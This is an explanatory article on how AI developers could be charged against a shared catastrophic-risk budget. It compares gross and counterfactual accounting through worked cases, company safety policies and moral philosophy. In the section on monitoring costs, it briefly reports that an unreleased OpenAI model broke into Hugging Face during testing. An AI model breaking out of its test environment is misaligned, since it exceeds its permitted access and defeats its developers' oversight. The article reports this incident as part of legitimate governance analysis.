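# Gross and counterfactual charging of AI developers against a shared catastrophic risk budget

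## A shared risk budget and the two ways of charging it

Gross charging and counterfactual charging are two ways to calculate how much of a shared risk budget each developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has used. The budget is the largest total probability of catastrophe per year that all developers together may cause. "Catastrophe" covers events such as a biological attack that terrorists planned with a model's help, a cyberattack that brings down critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control. A developer's gross charge is the risk its models would pose if no rival's models existed. Its counterfactual charge, which many authors call its marginal risk, is the total risk with the developer present minus the total risk if it were absent and its rivals were unchanged.

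The choice between gross and counterfactual charging can decide whether an industry appears to be well within its risk budget or many times over it. If three companies each offer a model that would be enough for an attacker, none of them adds to the risk that the other two already pose. Under counterfactual charging, each company can then truthfully report zero added risk, even when the total risk is unacceptable. Gross charging counts the whole risk against each company, so the charges add up to three times the actual risk.

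### What the budget is and who draws on it

The idea of a risk budget comes from risk management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts the methods of older high-risk industries to AI, defines risk tolerance as "the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept" and holds that regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. A numerical tolerance works as a budget that developers may use to build models. The framework gives the example of a single developer dividing its own budget. If the developer wants to improve its models' coding, which raises the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, it reserves a larger share for cyber misuse. When several companies draw on one society-wide budget, someone also has to decide how much risk to charge to each company.

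Older industries mostly avoid that question because they limit a rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight-hours, and a manufacturer can meet that limit without knowing how many other aircraft are in the air. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a similar British nuclear limit, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. The paper's rocketry example is closer to a budget. The American launch industry used to have separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. It later switched to a combined limit of 100 in a million, so an operator with little blast risk can accept more risk from debris. A shared AI budget would extend that arrangement from several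 hazards under one operator to several operators, none of whom controls how much of the budget the others use.

The essay *Marginal risk is BS* counts three to ten developers at the frontier, depending on where one draws the line. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts twelve companies with a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. These companies offer broadly similar systems to overlapping sets of users, so an attacker may be able to choose between suppliers or combine several.

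Experts also tend to see the responsibility as collective. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who assigned primary accountability for most risks to general-purpose AI developers as a class, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave five of 24 risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophe, even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations. The study calls that level of risk over five years intolerable under many governance frameworks. If the experts' estimates also cover five years, 10% works out at about 2% a year. The 3% totals in the examples below are invented, but they are not very far from that figure.

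Charging a developer means counting some amount of risk against the shared budget and attributing it to that developer. A regulator could do this by rule, refusing any release that would take the total over the limit. A company can also charge itself, by comparing its own risk estimate with a threshold in its own policy. A third option is for the regulator to charge by fee. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the total computing power used in high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits, under which a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for each unit of compute. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and the scheme limits risk only indirectly. Its advantage is that a regulator can simply add up units of compute, whereas probabilities of catastrophe are harder to add, which causes most of the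 difficulty in this subject.

### A proposal for the budget, a live dispute over the accounting

As of December 2026, no regulator, technical standard or international agreement appears to run a numerical risk budget shared among AI developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code lets developers express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be summed across companies. Other governments have mostly set criteria for individual systems. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a South Korean law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill that all identify advanced models largely by training compute,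 with a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations in the Korean and Chinese texts.

The American agreements of autumn 2026 are voluntary. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord that President Trump published on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a document from the White House and some of the leading companies, as a path toward self-regulation. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and asked laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in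 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would then share a limit on capability, but not on total risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no provider had expressed even its own risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity. xAI gave only a severity figure for misuse, of a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. There is a good reason for this reticence. Koessler and colleagues judge current risk estimates too unreliable to settle a release decision by themselves, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger safeguards. The closest proposal to a numerical budget is *CENTRY* (2026), which sets a maximum allowable risk for each of an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, and requires the system's total to stay within the overall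 budget. However, it divides the budget among parts of one system, not among rival firms.

The budget is still a proposal, but the argument over how to count risk is already under way in company policies. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines against which developers measure their marginal risk, including human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* analyses how companies' current policies handle the comparison. A company that releases a model because an equally dangerous one is already on the market is charging itself counterfactually, even if nobody has set a budget.

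### The two charges in symbols

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Write N for the set of all developers and S for any group of them. Let v(S) be the probability of catastrophe in a given year when only the developers in S are active. Total risk is then v(N). With no developers active the value is zero, because the budget covers only the risk that developers cause. For a developer i:

- gross charge = v({i})
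- counterfactual charge = v(N) − v(N without i)

The gross and counterfactual charges both measure the risk that developer i adds relative to a baseline state of the world, and they differ only in the baseline. The gross charge uses a world with no AI developers, and the counterfactual charge uses a world that contains all of i's rivals.

Of these quantities, only v(N) describes the world as it is. Nobody can observe what would happen if a single developer were alone, or if one vanished and the rest carried on exactly as before. In practice the rest would pick up the missing company's customers, but the definition deliberately holds their conduct fixed. Both charges therefore rest on a model of a hypothetical world, and a regulator who chose either would have to say how to build that model.

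### Three cases against a 1% budget

In the substitute case, with three developers and a budget of 1% a year, any one developer's model is enough to create the full 3% risk. For example, an attack might need help from only one capable model, and the attackers would use whichever they could get. Then v(S) is 3% for any group of one, two or three developers. Each gross charge is 3%, and the three sum to 9%. Each counterfactual charge is 3% minus 3%, or zero, so the three sum to zero. The actual risk is three times the budget, yet by the counterfactual figures the industry has used none of it. The zeros are accurate in the sense that no developer could lower the risk by leaving alone. The risk falls only if all three leave or make their models safe.

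Exact substitution is a strong assumption. GovAI points out that a company that matches the risk of models already available leaves the total unchanged only under certain conditions. One is that the risk does not grow with the number of people who use risky models, which GovAI thinks is unlikely to hold (harm to mental health probably does grow with the number of users). So the true counterfactual charge here might be small but not zero.

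In the independent case, each developer carries its own 1% risk, perhaps because each might lose control of its system for reasons specific to that system. The chance that all three get through the year safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%, so the total risk is 2.97%. Without one of the developers, the total would be 1.99%. The gross charges are 1% each and sum to 3%, while the counterfactual charges are 0.98% each and sum to 2.94%. Both sums differ slightly from the total risk because two systems could fail in the same year. Gross charging counts such a year against both developers, but counterfactual charging counts it against neither because removing just one would not have prevented the catastrophe.

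Here both methods correctly show that the industry has used about three times its budget, but only if someone adds up the developers' charges. If each developer compared only its own 1% with the 1% limit, all three would pass.

*Marginal risk is BS* assumes something like independent risks from each developer. It argues that with three to ten developers, one developer's marginal risk should "naively" be three to ten times lower than the total, and that a reduction of that size would hardly make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. The arithmetic is right for independent risks but fails when developers are substitutes for one another. Marginal risk can then fall to zero, and a company's claim to add almost nothing is harder to dismiss if the company is judged by its marginal risk.

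In the joint case, the 3% risk arises only if all three developers take part, so v(S) is 3% for the full group and zero for every smaller one. Each gross charge is zero, because a developer alone would be harmless. Each counterfactual charge is the full 3%, because removing any one developer would eliminate the whole risk, and the three charges sum to 9%. GovAI gives a milder real-world version of this case, in which two models with slightly different capability profiles could do more harm in combination than any single model could alone.

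| Case | Total risk | Gross charge, each | Gross charges, sum | Counterfactual charge, each | Counterfactual charges, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 3% | 3% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 2.97% | 1% | 3% | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| Joint | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 9% |

The two methods give different results only when the developers' risks interact, and the direction of the error depends on the kind of interaction. When the risks are substitutes, counterfactual charging fails to show the overspending and gross charging exaggerates it. When they are complements (things that work only or mainly together), gross charging fails to show the overspending.

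This holds well beyond the three cases, and the reason is short. Let the developers arrive one at a time. The total risk equals what the first poses alone, plus what the second adds to the first, plus what the third adds to the other two. Suppose that a developer adds less risk the more rivals are already active, as happens with substitutes. A developer's gross charge is what it adds when nobody else is there, so it is the most that developer can add at any point in the order. Its counterfactual charge is what it adds when everybody else is there, so it is the least. The gross charges must then sum to at least the total, and the counterfactual charges to at most the total. If a developer adds more risk the more rivals are active, both inequalities turn round. (Averaging a developer's addition over every possible order of arrival gives its Shapley share, which divides the total exactly.)

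Even if the developers' risks are statistically independent, some gap remains, because a catastrophe in a given year counts once however many developers cause it. At 1% each, the gap is a few hundredths of a percentage point. At 30% each it would be large, with a total risk of 65.7%, gross charges that sum to 90% and counterfactual charges that sum to 44.1%. The same problem arises in *CENTRY* within a single AI system. Keeping the sum of the component risks within the budget guarantees that the system stays within it only if the budget also has room for the error that comes from splitting the risk into parts.

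### Which world to subtract

In 2024, before most of the current company policies existed, Koessler and colleagues raised the question of how to count rivals' AI systems. They distinguished dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from dangers that AI creates, such as an AI system acting beyond human control. For the first kind, they thought a threshold should usually refer to the increase in risk. They wanted that increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They left open whether the baseline should be the world without current AI systems or the world with them, and if with them, whether it should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. They said that somebody needed to define the baseline clearly.

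In the substitute case, the answer changes a developer's charge from 3% to zero. The charge also falls to zero under a related suggestion in the same paper, that a developer should answer for a harm only if its model passes the "but-for" test from law, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without the model. With three interchangeable models on the market, removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm, so none of the three passes the test.

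Koessler and colleagues also asked whether an estimate should account for systems that competitors are expected to release but have not yet released. They worried that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. This can happen even if no company is reckless to begin with.

Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still list the matter among the field's open problems. Developers have no shared baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues see a risk of a "boiling frog" dynamic when baselines shift as new models come out: absolute risk (the level itself, not the difference from a baseline) could rise across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

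## The case for charging only the risk a developer adds

Counterfactual charging judges a developer the way people ordinarily judge a decision, by comparing what happens if they go ahead with what happens if they don't. Suppose that one of the three developers in the substitute case spends heavily on safeguards and makes its own model harmless. Attackers switch to one of the other two models, so the total risk stays at 3%. The developer's gross charge falls from 3% to zero, even though nobody is safer. Its counterfactual charge is zero both before and after the work, which accurately reflects that the safeguards didn't reduce the total risk.

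Safeguards are expensive enough for this to matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's newest monitoring system at roughly 20%. A company that takes on this expense while its rivals don't will want to know what it gets in return. GovAI grants that scaling back a safeguard seems reasonable on its face if the safeguard does not make the world appreciably safer. The company could instead spend the money on a safeguard that makes an appreciable difference.

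Cutting back on monitoring would be a poor way to save, however. OpenAI made the monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. A rival's lax monitoring does not reduce the harm from an escape at OpenAI, so the escape risk a developer adds is close to its whole escape risk, and counterfactual charging gives it almost no discount. The argument for counterfactual charging is strongest for misuse, where an attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere.

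GovAI gives two examples of similar reasoning in other fields. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In research on dangerous pathogens, people occasionally argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. Neither precedent fits AI very well. A new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model runs alongside its rivals, and pathogen laboratories face stricter regulation than AI developers do.

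### From open models to rival models

In AI, this way of thinking took hold in the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One of the works that GovAI cites for its spread is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They asked how much risk open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as search engines. Under their framework, an assessor names the threat, estimates the risk that existed without open models and the defences already in place, and only then looks for evidence of what open models add. The assessor then judges how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, and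 concluded that the evidence was too thin to say how much risk open models added.

They were comparing a whole class of models with the alternatives to it. A company that compares its model with a rival's is comparing two members of that class. If every company does that, nobody counts the risk the whole class has added.

Developers still use the original comparison for open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits of openness against its marginal risks at each stage of a model's life. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release. Because only the difference counts, this comparison can leave out a danger however large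 it is. Tse and colleagues partly guard against that by adopting "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, including loss of control, from a companion framework.

They also point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. This complicates the counterfactual charge, because a released model would stay in circulation even if the company went out of business the next day. Calculating the risk the company added therefore means comparing the world with one in which it never released the model. Comparing it with one in which the company vanished today would give roughly zero.

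### Why a difference can be easier to measure

Defenders also argue that a change in risk is easier to measure than its absolute level. A catastrophe is rare, and its probability depends on circumstances that nobody has good data about, such as how many groups want to carry out a biological attack. GovAI accepts that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. For example, an experimenter who doesn't know how many terrorists there are can still give some novices a model and others only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a laboratory task.

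Even if the experiment shows that a model doubles the chance of a successful attack, somebody still has to estimate the chance without the model, because the risk budget is in percentage points.

The advantage shrinks again when a company compares its model with a rival's. It can easily withhold its own model from a control group, but to measure what its model adds beyond a rival's, it has to know what an attacker could get from the rival's model. GovAI says the company must judge whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rival has equivalent safeguards, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Public claims about a model may be incomplete or exaggerated, and some safeguards are secret or can't be seen in the model's behaviour. A company that overestimates its rival's capabilities or underestimates its rival's safeguards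 will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own.

Companies find even the first of these judgments hard to make about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the relevant risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a randomised trial. Anthropic had earlier been unable to make a good enough case that the risk was low. So the measurement argument is sound for comparisons with a world without the model, where an experimenter can test both conditions, but it gives much less support to comparisons with competitors.

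### The careful developer that stops alone

The collective-action argument has had the most influence on company policy. Anthropic sets it out in the introduction to the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. But the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

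Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. The difference is largest for AI systems that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer with such systems be able to show that even top-tier states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, extensive monitoring of its own AI development, and several other measures it thinks it can achieve. Even the recommended level of security depends on other companies' conduct, because developers under a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats.

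Karnofsky, whom GovAI quotes on the "high-stakes, global technology race", makes a more practical version of the argument. He helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity, and that a company that paused to raise the alarm would now mostly look deluded while its rivals found it easier to recruit and raise money. He also thinks that protecting models against the best-resourced states within about two years would require either a pause that might last years or a security effort that slowed development just as much. He accepts that pausing alone could sometimes be right, but he objects to promising it in advance, when nobody can specify the right circumstances.

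The counterfactual charge reflects only part of this reasoning. Its definition holds rivals' conduct fixed, so it can account for the loss of a careful developer's research, or the fact that a careless developer now leads, but not for a rival that speeds up because it sees an opening. A regulator who wanted to include such reactions would have to forecast them, and the forecast would probably come from the company whose charge depended on it.

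A company's level of caution can also change. A developer that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival becomes less careful, which weakens the reason for keeping it in the race. The argument works best for small concessions by a company that remains much safer than its rivals.

The argument does not lead only to lenient charging. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses nearly the same premise to argue for legislation. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, he argues that even if most developers are cautious, one that abandons its safeguards can put the public at risk, so the law has to bind all of them. The report also describes his announcement on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks. A company that makes the collective-action argument can evidently still slow down by itself for a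 while. The argument is about long or open-ended pauses, without specifying how long is too long.

### How companies wrote the argument into their policies

In October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's wording changed the most. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. The example was a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence.

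The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote, which applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards because its "incremental increase in risk" would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the part from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The first version had justified relaxing safeguards on the grounds that Anthropic's AI might help to prevent a catastrophe, whereas the second justified it on the grounds that Anthropic would not add much risk, which is plain counterfactual charging. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment that had made an exception necessary, and relies more on public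 reporting.

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers a rival that releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, which OpenAI says could limit how far its own safeguards can reduce risk. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards that it requires for that capability, subject to four provisos:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
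- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- it shares information to support that claim.

Only the first of these follows from counterfactual reasoning. If attackers can already get everything they need from a rival, it makes no difference whether OpenAI's safeguards are slightly stronger or weaker than the rival's. OpenAI added the third proviso to avoid a race to the bottom, which means it did not trust the counterfactual test to work by itself.

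OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses from rival models and public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI's policy requires public acknowledgement when the company lowers a requirement but not when it makes this judgment, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a release without any announcement.

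Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. According to GovAI, the company removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security against theft. Under this provision, the company may lower the recommended security level for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Google DeepMind also argues that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them.

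Microsoft and Amazon, in the 2025 texts that GovAI quotes, make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous. Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, which may or may not include other companies' models. A model that adds little to what is available may never reach the threshold for requiring safeguards, so neither company needs an exception for reckless rivals.

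Meta's 2025 framework had the strictest counterfactual test. It set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test, so the first dangerous model on the market would stop meeting it once a rival released an equivalent.

Meta has since changed the wording. In the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Two models can each contribute substantially to the same attack even if either alone would have been enough, so Meta can no longer avoid the threshold just by showing that its model was replaceable. Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and describes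 its weapons thresholds in terms of uplift. But it uses the reference class mainly to anticipate risks and to choose tests and safeguards. The change removes the clearest example of a pure counterfactual test from AI companies' policies.

OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. Under that framework, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards, with no exception for what rivals do. But the document supplements the Preparedness Framework rather than replacing it. In August, as Constantin reported, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified a model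 called Astra as the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI then published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, covering alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and other safeguards from training to deployment. InfoQ's summary includes a commitment to pause internal training or delay a release if a model falls short of safety standards, and mentions no allowance for competitors' conduct. It isn't clear whether the rewrite will keep the competitor clause of April 2025.

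### Whether any company has used a clause

There appears to be no confirmed case of a company publicly invoking one of these clauses. GovAI described them in October 2025 without reporting that anyone had used one, and Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Under its own rules, OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment. The decisions it publicised in the summer of 2026 instead slowed its training. Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

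This is only weak evidence that comparisons with rivals have made no difference. In the passages GovAI quotes, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon do not promise to announce when a comparison has affected a decision. A company can also change its policy before it needs an exception, as Anthropic did in February 2026, anticipating a situation that it said had not happened. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke its escape clause, and thought that defensible, but on balance preferred to change the policy first.

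### Three developers in one race

The counterfactual position is hardest to defend when the total risk is very high and several developers could each cause the disaster. In an example from an online discussion of marginal risk, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of aligning its system (getting it to act as its developers intend) well enough that it doesn't kill everyone. The first developer to build such a system determines the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones. All three are equally likely to be first. The probabilities cover the whole race, not a single year.

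The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance that somebody builds the system is 99.2%. The chance that the system is not aligned is 90%, so the total risk is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28%. With only two developers, the chance that somebody builds it is 96%, and the risk is 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points. Since the three developers are identical, each has a counterfactual charge of 2.88 points, and the charges sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk.

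Adding more developers makes this worse. With five such developers, the total risk rises slightly, to 89.97%, but each developer's charge falls to about 0.12% and the sum to less than 0.6%. The charges are this small because counterfactual charging treats every developer as though it were the last to arrive, even though the first alone would pose a risk of 72%.

The same example also illustrates the collective-action argument. Suppose the third developer is more careful than the other two and has a 50% chance of aligning its system. Because it may win the race, its presence lowers the total risk from 86.4% to about 76%. Its counterfactual charge is therefore about minus 10 percentage points, although it would pose a 40% risk alone. Gross charging would penalise this developer for taking part, even though everyone would be less safe if it left. Given these assumptions, the case for charging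 a developer only for its effect on total risk is very strong.

The charge becomes negative, meaning that the third developer reduces the total risk, once its own chance of success at alignment exceeds about 19%, against 10% for its rivals. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within nine points. If all three developers had a 10% chance, but each believed that its own was 20%, each would conclude that it was lowering the total risk by about 0.4 points. All three would stay in the race, believing this was justified, and the total risk would still be 89.28%.

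Defenders of counterfactual charging can accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that 2.88% is the right figure for the third company's board if it is deciding whether to leave the race. Leaving would reduce the risk from 89.28% to 86.4%, so it would mislead the board to say that 72%, or even a third of the total, was at stake. The board might reasonably judge that it could achieve more by staying and improving its chances at alignment. Defenders would also say that the three charges need not sum to the total, because each assumes that the other two developers carry on, and adding them mixes assumptions that can't all be true at once. To find out what the whole industry adds, they would say, a regulator should use the same method to ask what would happen if all three stopped together, which gives 89.28%.

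## The case for charging a developer's whole risk

Gross charging instead assumes that all rivals stop, and charges a developer for the risk that would remain if it carried on alone. This figure matters for reducing the total risk. In the substitute case, it is 3% for each developer, and the total stays at 3% as long as even one of them keeps an unsafe model.

The gross charge also depends only on the developer's own conduct. If two of the three developers fix their models, the third's counterfactual charge rises from zero to 3% even though it has changed nothing, while its gross charge stays at 3%. A company can plan around the gross charge because its rivals can't change it. The company can also estimate it with the simpler experiment, which compares its model with a search engine and requires no guesses about rivals.

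A company also cannot reduce its gross charge by pointing to a more dangerous competitor. GovAI finds it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Gross charging still requires the assessor to imagine a world without the rivals' models. The assessor has to keep the developer's own model as it is, even if it was trained partly on a rival's outputs and might have been weaker had that rival never existed.

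### An essay against marginal risk

In *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay in his newsletter The Real AI, the machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger compares an AI company to a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous for research. The laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't excuse the first laboratory. People sometimes accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse, but seldom from someone who is putting everybody's life at risk.

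The example is a weaker objection to counterfactual charging than it seems. If leaks at the two laboratories are independent, the first laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly risk from the second, so its counterfactual charge is almost as high as its gross charge. The example does show that it is wrong to treat one's own risk as small because other people are taking risks too. For the two methods to give very different charges, the example would need a pandemic that was going to happen anyway.

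Krueger's other objections are about how companies would use the concept. A company can make its marginal risk look small by making the same progress in smaller, more frequent releases. If one big release would add a percentage point of risk, ten small releases might add a tenth of a point each. Krueger mentions that a limit on how fast a company may add marginal risk might solve this, but had not seen anyone propose one. This tactic works only if the baseline includes the company's own earlier models. A counterfactual charge measured against a world without the developer would count the risk from all ten releases.

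The essay also warns that when ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. That is a reason to add up the charges, whether they are gross or counterfactual.

The objection most relevant to a shared budget is that marginal reasoning works against cooperation. Krueger thinks developers should coordinate so that nobody builds a system with unacceptable risks. If each company is judged by the risk it adds, every company can pass while the unacceptable risk remains.

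One reader answered that people don't justify working on advanced AI in this way, but do it because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. That is the argument for a negative counterfactual charge, and it is stronger than the one Krueger attacks. Krueger replied that the criticism was of institutions' use of marginal risk, whatever individuals' motives. The company policies support Krueger here. Anthropic's 2024 footnote and OpenAI's competitor clause both allowed weaker safeguards on the grounds that the added risk would be small, and neither required the company to show that it was improving the odds of a good future.

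The race between three developers in the previous section also came from a comment on the essay. Krueger accepted its arithmetic and added a footnote with two reasons why the original estimate of marginal risk was too high. Two systems might each be enough to cause the same catastrophe, and developers use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the others probably are too. Krueger added that having more developers also increases competition, which may encourage risk-taking. If the three 1% risks in the independent case instead all came from one flaw in shared technology, the total would be 1% and no developer would add anything to it. Copying one another's methods would therefore lower companies' counterfactual charges without making any of them safer.

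### Harm that several people do together

Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse since at least 1975, when Jonathan Glover published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In its best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The bandits begin to have moral doubts about a second raid, so this time each takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

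Glover answers with a "principle of divisibility". Where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. A bandit who takes a hundredth of each of 100 lunches does as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch. The principle supports gross charging less than one might expect, because the bandits' fractions add up exactly to the total harm.

Another of Glover's examples is closer to the substitute case. A scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else will do it otherwise. Glover's case against taking the job relies mainly on side effects. The scientist could do something more useful, and refusing on principle might make such work less respectable among colleagues. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to make refusing the better choice. He is also wary of people who refuse only so that they won't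 be the ones who bring about the evil, since others may suffer as a result.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the argument that best fits the substitute case. In its example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit measures harm counterfactually, so an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Given that Y fires, X's shot makes no difference, so X does not harm the victim, and by the same reasoning neither does Y. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd.

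Parfit keeps the counterfactual definition of harm but adds that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He identifies the set by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Neither X nor Y could have prevented the death alone, but together they could have. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that group is larger than it needs to be, so Astaire is not responsible.

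When three AI models are interchangeable, the smallest group of developers that can remove the risk is all three, so a counterfactual charge of zero doesn't absolve any of them. But Parfit concludes only that each member of the group acts wrongly. He doesn't say how much harm to charge to each developer.

Parfit's test can also excuse a developer that gross charging would condemn. In a variation, X has tricked the man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y kills him painlessly first, as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. Y would not have acted without the poison, so X alone could have prevented the death and Y is not in the group. A safety-minded company that says it would never have built dangerous models if others weren't already building them claims to be in Y's position. A defender of gross charging can fairly reply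 that any company can make this claim and nobody can easily check it.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues instead that a moral theory has a problem only if people who all succeed in following it still cause the harm together. If everyone else is certain to cause the harm regardless, it argues, a lone attempt to cooperate is pointless and the fault lies with the others. By that standard, one careful developer among reckless ones may reasonably judge itself by the counterfactual charge. But if all three developers in the substitute case follow the same rule, all three comply and the risk stays at 3%. The philosophical case against counterfactual charging is therefore much stronger when a regulator applies the method to a whole industry than when one company uses it to make a decision.

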